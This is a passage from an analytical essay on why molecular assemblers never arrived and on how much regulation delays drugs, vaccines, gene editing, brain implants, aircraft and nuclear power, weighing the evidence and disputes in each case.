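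In 2026 this is still slow work on flat surfaces, usually in a vacuum. A sister company of the firm that prints Canada's banknotes holds patents on mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical force to put reactive molecules in place. But nobody has shown a machine that builds varied three-dimensional objects this way, let alone one that builds itself. The Foresight Institute's 2018 assessment still holds: there was promising progress towards very limited prototypes, but no sign that anyone was close to the full device.

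### Whether chemistry stood in the way

In 1997, two years after the Wired panel, Smalley told Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that he thought the assembler's arm would fail for two reasons. The robot's fingers would have to be smaller than the atoms they place, although they are made of atoms (the "fat fingers" problem). They would also have to let go of those atoms, which tend to stick (the "sticky fingers" problem). A reaction typically involves 10 or 20 nearby atoms, each free to move in three directions, so the machine would have to control up to 60 motions at once.

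He did not yet think this was fatal. With a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the finger, he said, "I think you can do it". He had also become less sure about timing. Wired had published his date of 2000 for an assembler, but he told Pescovitz there was "no sensible way of telling" when nanotechnology would take off.

In 2001 Smalley argued in Scientific American that such machines were impossible, and in 2003 he and Drexler exchanged open letters in Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip every atom. He said assemblers would press reactive molecules together, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that water-based chemistry can't make materials like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water or enzymes, using mechanical positioning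 to control the reactions. Smalley thought Drexler was ignoring how subtle chemistry is, and by the end each man believed the other had avoided the question.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley settled the debate. Smalley's claim of impossibility was too strong, because the Cornell experiment had already shown that a needle can carry a molecule to a target, bond it there and let go. But that was one reaction at a very low temperature, and it didn't show that a billion could be done reliably. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil sided with Drexler and said that Drexler's thesis contained "existence proofs" for each main component, such as a mechanical computer whose molecular locks could switch 20 billion times a second. He also admitted that nobody had fully specified an assembler. Calculations can show that a part would work once built, but they don't show how to build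 it with existing tools, or that the parts would work together.

The British physicist Richard Jones made a better case against the design in his 2004 book *Soft Machines*. He argued that at this scale heat constantly shakes machines, surfaces stick together strongly, and parts bend easily. Cells use these conditions. Their proteins change shape as they are jostled, and molecules drift to where they are needed. A design with rigid gears and conveyors would have to overcome the same conditions, so Jones expected useful nanomachines to resemble biology more than rigid machinery.

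Heat is an example of a problem whose solution has a drawback. Random thermal motion can push a molecular ratchet backwards when it should only move forwards. The chance of this at each step is roughly exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy the ratchet uses per step and *kT* is the typical energy of thermal motion. If *E* is 20 times *kT*, the chance is about 2 in a billion, so a ratchet taking a million steps per second would slip about once every eight minutes. Doubling the energy would reduce this to about once in 7,500 years, but would also double the waste heat.

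Contamination is harder to dismiss by calculation. Even in a vacuum where a stray gas molecule hits any given spot only once a week, about 1 percent of a highly reactive surface would be contaminated after an hour and forty minutes. A sealed box, colder parts or a better vacuum would help, but each makes experiments slower and more expensive. An atom slightly out of place can also cause a later reaction to fail.

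Approaches that resemble biology advanced faster than rigid machines, as expected if physical and chemical obstacles caused the delay. But they also received much more money, so we can't tell from their success how much of the difference is due to physics and chemistry. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides, a pioneer of molecular self-assembly, made an observation that also fits this explanation. He told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as scientists gained expertise in building at this scale.

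### Money, large projects and fear

Supporters of assemblers often blame the way governments spent research money. In 2000 the United States announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which has since spent more than $40 billion, nearly all of it on materials, electronics, medicine and tools rather than assemblers. The Foresight Institute says Drexler's vision helped launch the programme, and argues that Smalley, the programme's leading scientific spokesman, turned against the vision because he feared for the funding. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in Wired that self-copying nanomachines might escape human control, and voters frightened by this might not have wanted to pay for nanotechnology.

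The timing counts against part of this story. Smalley was already describing fat and sticky fingers in 1997, before Joy's article and before the programme existed. At that point he considered the problem difficult but thought a catalyst might solve it, and he later concluded that it was impossible to solve. Fear for the funding could explain that change, and he had an interest in the matter because he directed what MIT Technology Review described as a new $33 million centre for nanoscale science. But we can't judge from his motives whether he was right about the chemistry.

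J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who also blames regulation for slowing technology in general, makes a broader argument about public money. He thinks it gave scientists a reason to discredit rival ideas, because that was an easier way to win grants than making progress. If he is right, work on assemblers should have gone better where researchers had dedicated funding for atom-scale construction. In the early 1990s, Japan's government announced $185 million for nanotechnology and also funded a project to build complex structures atom by atom. That work improved the microscopes and the science of surfaces but didn't produce an assembler. This is only weak evidence against Hall, because the Japanese teams weren't trying to build Drexler's design.

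Protein design is a better test because it was the first step on Drexler's own route, and drug companies and health agencies had strong reasons to fund protein research regardless of assemblers. Designers still needed 17 years after Drexler's book to make a protein with a new shape, and about 35 before they could routinely design proteins for many purposes. If a popular and well-funded first step took that long, the whole route was unlikely to be finished within 20 or 30 years under ordinary funding.

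McCluskey accepts that ordinary funding wasn't enough. He argues that Drexler assumed at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. In McCluskey's view, the United States could put its best people in charge of projects that large only from about 1940 to 1969, and lost the ability once people stopped fearing conquest by the Soviet Union. He argues that companies and investors wouldn't fund the research instead, because it might take 10 to 20 years and others could copy the results. The first assemblers would mostly help people build better assemblers, so their developers could still lose out to later competitors, just as early work on operating systems did little to protect IBM and Bell Labs from Microsoft.

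This explains why nobody made a serious attempt, but it doesn't show whether one would have succeeded. The Manhattan Project's physicists knew which materials they needed and could try several ways of producing them at once. A similar project for assemblers in 1990 would have started without a full design or the tools to build most of the parts. It might have saved decades or wasted billions of dollars.

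McCluskey's explanation also implies that another of Drexler's forecasts failed. He had predicted that competition between companies and between countries would make advances in useful or military technology "virtually unstoppable", but no company or military treated the assembler as worth racing to build. McKendree, writing for the Foresight Institute, expected many researchers to wait until somebody had demonstrated a first mechanical component before they started work. He thought this unwise, because the time between the first component and large-scale use might be too short for them to catch up. But if everyone waits for someone else's demonstration, it may never happen.

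Public fear is the weakest of the explanations. At most, it made a small field less respectable. Fear after Joy's article in 2000 could not have slowed laboratory work on assemblers much, because there was hardly any to slow. By then Drexler's ideas had been in print for fourteen years and had led mostly to theory and computer simulations. Countries where people were less afraid did not build an assembler either.

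The obstacles and the lack of a large project probably both mattered, and they reinforced each other. A difficult technology with no useful products along the way attracts little money, so nobody finds out how difficult it is. The early steps suggest that 2014 was too early even for a well-funded effort, but they don't show how long one would have taken.

### Whether approval rules could have mattered

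Nobody needed official permission to design an assembler on a computer or to move atoms under a microscope. Neither the American law of 2003 nor the rules the European Union adopted in 2009 prevented anyone from building a molecular arm. The American law funded research and set up committees to study its effects on society, and the European rules covered nanomaterials in cosmetics such as sunscreen.

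Rules can slow a technology before it exists if investors expect them to block sales later. This could have happened to molecular nanotechnology, especially cell-repair machines, which would need approval like other medical treatments. But McCluskey gives two reasons investors stayed away, the long wait and the difficulty of keeping the profits, and both would have applied without regulation.

Many of the people calling for controls were assembler enthusiasts. Drexler wanted society to speed up some developments and slow down others, so that protective technologies would arrive before dangerous ones. He also warned that a ban in the democracies would not stop the rest of the world. In 2000 the Foresight Institute published voluntary safety guidelines that advised developers against building machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. No developer has yet come close to building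 an assembler that could do this.

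## How long testing and approval delay medical technologies

Regulatory delay is easier to study in medicine than in mind uploading or molecular assemblers, because almost every new drug needs official approval and companies and agencies record the dates. Governments have also changed the rules often enough for economists to compare outcomes before and after.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

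To develop a new drug, researchers first look for a molecule that affects a disease and test it in cells and animals. Human trials normally follow in three phases. The company then sends the results to a regulator, whose staff check the data and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

The laboratory times below come from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The trial and review times cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates cover the same decade and come from an industry study that CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* summarises.

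| Stage | Purpose | Typical time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a promising molecule | 4.5 years | Few |
| Preclinical tests | Check for harm in cells and animals | 1 year | Not measured here |
| Phase I | Find a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | See whether the drug seems to work, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
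| Phase III | Compare it with a placebo or another treatment, often in thousands | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Official review | Decide whether to permit sale | 1.3 years | 91% |

The FDA's review takes about 12 percent of the 10.5 years between the first human trial and approval, and about 8 percent of the full 16 years of development. The share is smaller for cancer drugs. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports a median of 75 months for human trials and 6 months for review.

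About 8 percent of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market, based on multiplying the four success rates. The rate ranges from 19 percent for blood disorders to under 5 percent for cancer and lung disease, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*. The 10.5 years describe only the drugs that succeeded. A prediction that a particular drug now in phase I will be on sale in ten years will usually be wrong because the drug fails, even if the forecaster estimated the time well.

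Trials have been getting longer. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median for clinical development at 10 years in 2025, as long as at any point in the past decade. IQVIA, a company that sells health data and runs trials, blames slow patient recruitment, long trials and gaps between trials. Companies can shorten some of this time without a change in the law. Cancer drugs given only to patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 59 months in trials, compared with 94 months for other cancer drugs, although the FDA reviewed both groups in about 6 months.

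As with the artificial heart, some of the trial time may also be regulatory delay. One sign is that drugs with accelerated approval finish their trials about three years sooner. For these drugs, the FDA accepts an early measure such as a shrinking tumour instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. But the FDA reserves the programme for promising drugs for serious diseases, and some of them would have moved quickly anyway, so the looser standard may not have saved all three years.

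### The American law of 1962

Until 1962, an American company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and it could begin selling it unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. The 1962 amendments made companies prove that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human tests and removed the time limit. Companies then submitted far more paperwork. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic ten years later.

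The economist Sam Peltzman made the most influential estimate of what the law cost. From 1951 to 1962, 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient reached the American market each year, but from 1963 to 1970 only 16.1 did. To work out how many would have arrived without the law, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market and fewer when many drugs are already available. He fitted an equation to the years from 1948 to 1962:

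new drugs in a year = *a* + *b* × prescriptions + *c* × spending on doctors − *k* × drugs already introduced

Peltzman's equation, which used logarithms of three-year averages for prescriptions and spending, predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the entire shortfall of about 25 a year to the 1962 law. By his estimate, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year that they would have wasted on ineffective drugs. But they lost $300–400 million a year because companies introduced fewer drugs and could tell doctors less about them, and another $50 million because competition weakened. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

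Peltzman's argument is weakest where it attributes the shortfall to the law. He had only fifteen years of data, and his equation covers the demand for drugs but not how hard they were to discover. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that his method therefore counts the effects of any other change after 1962 as effects of the law. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Safety testing was becoming more thorough and more expensive as the science advanced. The sedative thalidomide had also just injured thousands of babies, which made doctors and companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

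The evidence is against another of the FDA's defences, that the number of important new drugs hadn't fallen at all. New drugs made up 20 percent of prescription drug sales in 1957–1961 but 5.5 percent in 1967–1971, and Peltzman's expert ratings suggested that fewer than a tenth of new drugs had been ineffective even before the law.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules, to separate the law's effect from other causes. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If everything except the American law affected both countries equally, the law roughly halved the productivity of American research. That effect is large but much smaller than Peltzman's method implies. Britain is an imperfect comparison because it also began checking the safety of new drugs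 in the 1960s, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet the American rules.

These studies count missing drugs and don't measure how late the others were. Before 1962, a drug took about two years to go from its first human test to approval, according to an estimate Peltzman used. By the mid-1970s this had become "the better part of a decade", according to the Cato Institute's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*. Some of the extra time was regulatory delay, and some was spent validating the drugs. Controlled trials showed whether drugs worked, which doctors needed to know, and companies would have adopted some of the newer safety tests even if no law had required them.

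### Comparisons between countries

Another way to isolate regulatory delay is to compare when the same drug becomes available in different countries. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, did this for the United States and Britain. The Cato Institute's *Rx* reports that his team found three to four times as many new drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and early 1979. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many reached Britain first.

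The FDA caused some of this delay. It approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that a single official who distrusted drug companies had been able to block them. But getting a drug earlier isn't always better. At a 1973 Senate hearing, senators pressed Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans couldn't get, and he mentioned practolol, a British heart drug. Its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later because it had damaged some patients' eyes and the linings of their abdomens.

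Today the United States usually gets new drugs first, and the differences between countries depend mostly on when companies apply. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* covers 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018. Median review times ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 months in the European Union, and the FDA's was 9.6 months. The median delay before a company applied ranged from zero in the United States to 18.5 months in Australia. In 2024 Japan had the fastest reviews of six regulators, at 290 days, but companies applied there a median of 727 days after their first application elsewhere, according to RAPS's *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times*.

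Laws can still affect when companies apply. Most rich countries other than the United States assess whether a new drug is worth its price, and companies may put off applying where they expect to earn less. Drugs with at least moderate benefits over existing treatments reached regulators about six months earlier on average than drugs with little added benefit. None of these comparisons can reveal a delay that all the countries share, such as the time taken by a trial that every regulator requires.

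### Paying for faster reviews

The clearest evidence about the review itself comes from a 1992 American law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines of 6 months for priority drugs and 12 months, later 10, for the rest. The law didn't change the standard of evidence, so its effect on review times can be separated from the length of trials.

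Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall, or six to seven months, to the user fee law, with most of its effect coming in the first five years. A good part of the old review time therefore seems to have been regulatory delay in the strict sense, since more staff and a deadline could remove it. Review times have stayed low. The FDA's drugs centre took a median of 11.8 months to review the new drugs it approved in 2024, according to Citeline.

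The deadlines may have made drugs less safe, but this is disputed. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first published evidence that they did, but the FDA found errors in his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports corrected figures. Of 88 drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline, 15 percent later received a severe safety warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

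*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more data. It found that the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate dropped sharply after the deadline. The paper then compared 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a new severe warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high.

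Drugs approved just before the deadline may be riskier partly because reviewers approve easy cases early and need all the available time for doubtful ones, which would be riskier under any system. This can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison group also includes drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and many of those must have been doubtful too. The criticism in *Time Enough for Safety* is more damaging. When Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered errors in the data and adjusted for more differences between the drugs, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an interest in the result, but safety withdrawals are rare and reclassifying a few could easily change it. Carpenter's finding is best treated as a reason for concern about rushed decisions. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that a steady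 ten-month review is more dangerous than a two-year one.

### Harmful approvals and delayed benefits

A regulator can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful, or hold back one that would have helped. Trying harder to avoid one error makes the other more likely, at least until there is better evidence.

Thalidomide is the standard example of the first error. A West German company began selling it in 1957, and more than 10,000 babies around the world were born with missing or deformed limbs and other injuries before it left the market. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data, and the drug did not go on sale at the time. But the company had already given 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors as an "experiment", which the law then barely regulated. Seidman reports that ten American babies were born with deformities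 as a result. The delay itself prevented harm, because evidence from Europe arrived while the FDA was still waiting. The drug later proved useful, and the FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict controls to prevent pregnancy.

The people harmed by a delay are harder to identify than those harmed by an approved drug, and this affects how officials behave. In the 1970s, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he couldn't find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were too frequent to count. The pressure became less one-sided in the late 1980s, when AIDS activists campaigned for faster access to experimental drugs.

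In *Cost-benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to measure both errors. They estimated that the faster reviews after 1992 gave patients 140,000 to 310,000 additional years of life by bringing drugs to them sooner. They also calculated that if the law were to blame for every drug that entered review under it and later left the market for safety reasons, the loss would be at most about 56,000 years of life.

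That second number depends heavily on the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson's team relied on voluntary reports to the FDA from doctors and patients, which implied about 1,350 deaths. People report only a small fraction of side effects, and they are especially unlikely to report one as common as a heart attack. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues instead compared patients' medical records and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, of which about 44 percent would have been fatal. An FDA official disputed this estimate because it depends on a series of assumptions. If the lower figure of 88,000 cases is right, Vioxx took about 630,000 years of life, twice the largest estimate of the years gained from faster reviews.

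Fast review does not explain all of that. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, six months after Merck applied, and the first trial to show a clear excess of heart attacks reported its results in March 2000. An ordinary ten-month review would have ended before those results came out. A two-year review, like those of 1991, would still have been under way, but reviews that long would also have delayed every useful drug.

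### COVID-19 vaccines in eleven months

The COVID-19 vaccines show how far governments and companies can compress testing and approval when they have a strong enough reason.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the genome of the virus |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it |
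| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech both start their large final trials |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies to the FDA for emergency authorization |
| 2 December | Britain authorizes the Pfizer vaccine |
| 11 December | The United States authorizes it, followed a week later by Moderna's |

Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine 326 days after the coronavirus genome was published, and the United States authorized it nine days later. Full US approval followed in August 2021.

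Most of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time. The companies began each phase of testing before they had finished the previous one. They also manufactured doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked, because governments had paid for development or promised to buy the doses. Normally a company waits for good results before spending that much. Regulators read the data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The FDA's final review took 21 days, only about 6 percent of the total time.

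The developers couldn't speed up infection or the body's response to a vaccine. Pfizer gave two doses three weeks apart to about half of its more than 43,000 volunteers and a placebo to the others, then waited for people to fall ill. There were 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). A larger trial would have reached 170 cases sooner, but side effects can take weeks to appear even in a large trial. The FDA wanted half the volunteers followed for at least two months after their second dose.

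Regulation caused a little of the delay in getting Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer had planned to look at its trial results after 32 infections, but dropped the plan after talks with the FDA and waited for at least 62. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers could have shown sooner whether the vaccines worked, but Britain began the first study to infect volunteers with the virus only in March 2021. No such study could have included enough people to find rare side effects.

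Forecasters can't realistically expect an ordinary drug to match the eleven months that the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines took. Researchers had already spent years developing mRNA technology and studying the spike protein of related coronaviruses. Infections were also so common during the pandemic that the vaccine trials gathered enough cases quickly, which isn't possible when testing a treatment for a rare or slow-progressing disease.

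### CRISPR from 2012 to 2023

The gene-editing method CRISPR followed a more typical timeline. In June 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published a paper showing that a bacterial enzyme, guided by a short piece of RNA, could cut DNA at a place researchers chose. Other teams used it to edit human cells within months. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, which treats blood disorders, in 2023.

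Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them to produce a form of haemoglobin normally found before birth, and return them after chemotherapy has cleared space in the bone marrow. The first trial patient received edited cells in February 2019, almost seven years after the paper. Vertex, the company that led the trials, finished its application to the FDA in April 2023. Britain approved the treatment on 16 November, and the FDA approved it on 8 December. The FDA's review took eight months, or about 6 percent of the eleven and a half years from the paper to FDA approval.

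The trial for sickle cell disease had to be slow because it measured whether patients went at least twelve months in a row without a severe attack of pain. Of the 31 patients with enough follow-up, 29 did. The FDA caused one identifiable delay when it stopped the American trial from starting in May 2018 while it asked questions, then lifted the hold in October. The hold probably delayed approval by less than the four months it lasted, since the companies were already preparing to treat patients in Europe.

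### Neuralink's dates

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes a brain implant that lets paralysed people control a computer. Such a device needs the FDA's permission before its first human trial, and Musk repeatedly gave dates for that trial. A surgeon implanted the device in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, on 28 January 2024.

| When Musk spoke | His date for the first human implant | Timing error |
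|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | By the end of 2020 | About +3 years |
| February 2021 | Possibly by the end of 2021 | About +2 years |
| December 2021 | 2022 | About +1 year |
| November 2022 | In about six months | About +8 months |

Musk had said that some of these dates depended on the FDA, but regulation can't have caused the first two misses. Current and former employees told Reuters that Neuralink first asked for permission in early 2022, after both dates had passed. The FDA refused, then agreed in May 2023. The refusal therefore delayed Neuralink by at most about fifteen months, and it is probably why there was no implant in 2022. After the FDA agreed, Neuralink took another eight months to find a hospital and a patient.

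Part of the fifteen months was validation. The employees said the FDA was worried about the battery, whether surgeons could remove the device safely, and whether its tiny wires might move inside the brain. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of the wires had pulled out of place. He wasn't injured, and Neuralink recovered much of the lost performance by changing its software, but the concern about the wires was reasonable. The FDA's rules didn't prevent such implants in general, since other researchers had put electrodes into a paralysed man's brain in 2004 so that he could move a cursor.

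### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent American reforms have tried to speed up both reviews and trials. In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which promise a decision within one or two months for drugs that the commissioner considers important to the country. The first approval, in December 2025, was for an existing antibiotic that a company planned to make in Tennessee. Pink Sheet found that median review times for the 58 novel drugs approved in 2025 stayed close to the usual deadlines, so the vouchers had not yet changed the overall figures. Critics worry that such fast, politically directed reviews will be less careful, and Carpenter's disputed results give this concern some support.

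Other changes could save more time because they affect what companies must do before they apply. In April 2025 the FDA set out a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibody drugs with computer models and tests on human tissue. In November it described a route to approval for treatments tailored to very few patients, when researchers understand the cause of the disease and can show that the treatment corrects it. The case of KJ Muldoon, a baby in Philadelphia, inspired this route. Doctors designed a gene-editing treatment for him in about six months, and the FDA allowed them to use it within a week of their request. In February 2026 the agency's leaders said that one good trial with supporting evidence, instead of two trials, would normally be enough for approval, though the FDA had already accepted a single trial for many drugs.

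European negotiators agreed in December 2025 to cut the time for scientific assessment of a new drug from 210 days to 180. The 210 days exclude the time companies take to answer questions and the wait for a final legal decision, which is why the median total time was 430 days in 2024. Removing 30 days would shorten that by about 7 percent. The rules apply only after a transition period, so they can't have affected approvals yet. The European Commission has also proposed faster permission for trials that run in several countries.

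Nobody can yet measure how much time the changes to trials will save, because a drug that entered phase I in 2026 under the new American rules would not be approved until around 2036 at the usual pace.

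## Regulatory delay in nuclear power, crops, aircraft and self-driving cars

Economists have measured regulatory delays in medicine of months to several years. The engineer J. Storrs Hall thinks regulation has done far more harm in other fields. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* he argues that many of the machines people forecast in the 1950s and 1960s were possible, and that regulation and a culture hostile to technology stopped them.

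### Hall's argument

In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, Hall says that the usable energy available to people grew by roughly 7 percent a year for about 300 years, and that this growth stopped in the late twentieth century. Fifty more years of it would have given people about thirty times as much energy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Hall argues that energy use flattened because excessive regulation, which came from "green fundamentalism", kept countries from switching to nuclear power.

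Regulation could also explain why forecasts about computers did better than forecasts about physical machines. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars* notes that computing was the only technological revolution of the last fifty years that needed no more power than 1970s technology could supply. Programmers also rarely needed anyone's permission. But computer forecasts also did better in the Army forecasts, where any tested system counted as a success, so approval rules can't be the whole explanation.

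Hall learned to fly, compared flying car designs and modelled travel times. He concluded that there is "no technological or economic reason" for their absence, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Where Is My Flying Car?*. Anyone who built one would face the aviation regulator, the mayor, insurers, neighbours and lawsuits. Technology Liberation Front's *The Most Important Technology Policy Book of the Past Quarter Century* (2022) quotes Hall as saying that "the Great Stagnation was really the Great Strangulation". Hanson agreed with Hall's main thesis and said he had heard it from engineers all his life.

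*Where Is My Flying Car?* (Seliger, 2020) offers a simpler explanation: flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong. The history of small aircraft gives some support to both explanations. American manufacturers delivered more than 17,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, a decline they blamed on lawsuits. Congress then barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Deliveries roughly tripled by 2000 but stayed far below the old peak.

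One of Hall's figures is also badly wrong. He took an estimate that American lawsuits cost 2 percent of national income, compounded it from about 1980, and concluded that the economy would be twice as large without this cost. As a correction in The Roots of Progress points out, saving 2 percent is different from growing 2 percent faster. Abolishing the cost would give the economy a one-time gain of about 2 percent.

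A better test of the thesis is to compare places or periods with different rules. If permission was the main obstacle, a technology should have spread wherever permission was easy to get.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power matters most to Hall's argument and has the best data. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. Costs rose steeply for American reactors that were under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

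Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, reject that conclusion. They point out that South Korea was the only country where costs clearly fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from its nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also object to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. For France, they argue that adding interest and some missing engineering costs raises the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

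Overnight cost excludes interest, so it misses much of what a delay costs. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, which the owner borrows at 8 percent and spends evenly over the construction period. By opening day the owner owes about $6.4 billion if construction takes six years and $8.2 billion if it takes twelve, though the overnight cost is the same.

Both sides accept that cost trends differed between countries and that new rules after Three Mile Island raised American costs. They disagree about how much the accident explains. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before the accident, and that costs rose from the 1970s in nearly every country. American regulators can't have caused the increases in Canada or West Germany, but regulators in those countries may have tightened their own rules.

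China is the strongest case that high nuclear costs are avoidable. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China, overnight costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese builders typically finish a reactor in five or six years, while French and American builders need roughly twice as long. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*.

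Regulation is only one of several differences. Liu and his colleagues credit stable rules, cheap state loans, standard designs, productive workers and, above all, domestic suppliers, who make some parts for half the price of imports. The state also commits to projects earlier. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* reports that China has never cancelled or refused a reactor after its cabinet, the State Council, put it into the national strategy. A Chinese builder therefore faces less risk even if the safety standard is just as strict.

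Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tried to separate the causes of cost overruns in the United States. They first compared the costs of one standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor design stayed the same. A government cost report from the time cited numerous safety rules, designs that changed during construction, and low morale as causes.

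The team then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They modelled its cost from the volume of each material, its price, and how fast workers installed it, and assigned each change between 1976 and 2017 to a likely cause:

- About 30 percent of the increase came from safety staff and inspections interrupting work on site.
- Another 30 percent came from research and redesign, including a steel shell five times as thick.
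- The remaining 40 percent or so came from worsening performance on site for other reasons, such as missing tools and materials.

The first figure covers only the containment building, which accounts for 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, though people sometimes quote it as regulation's share of nuclear costs. It could understate the effect of safety on the building's cost, because the redesign also had safety goals. The thicker shell was part of a system that cools the reactor in an emergency without relying on operators. But a careful builder would have paid for some of the inspections even without regulation.

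*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares a typical American plant of 1987, which took 98 months to build, with a well-run one that took 72. In its model, the regulator caused 22 percent of the extra cost but only 13 percent of the extra time, or a little over three months. Late equipment caused 40 percent of the extra time. The regulator's share depends on the assumption that the regulator was to blame for all the rework due to unfinished designs. Both plants were built under American rules, so the comparison leaves out any cost or delay those rules added to every plant.

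Cost was the main limit on building nuclear plants in the United States and western Europe. The clearest evidence is the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina, which its owners abandoned in 2017 after spending $9 billion, even though it already had its licence. Regulation was one cause of the high costs, probably a large one in the United States around 1980. Nobody has a reliable figure for regulation's share of the costs, because the estimates of 20 to 30 percent cover only one building or the difference in cost between two plants.

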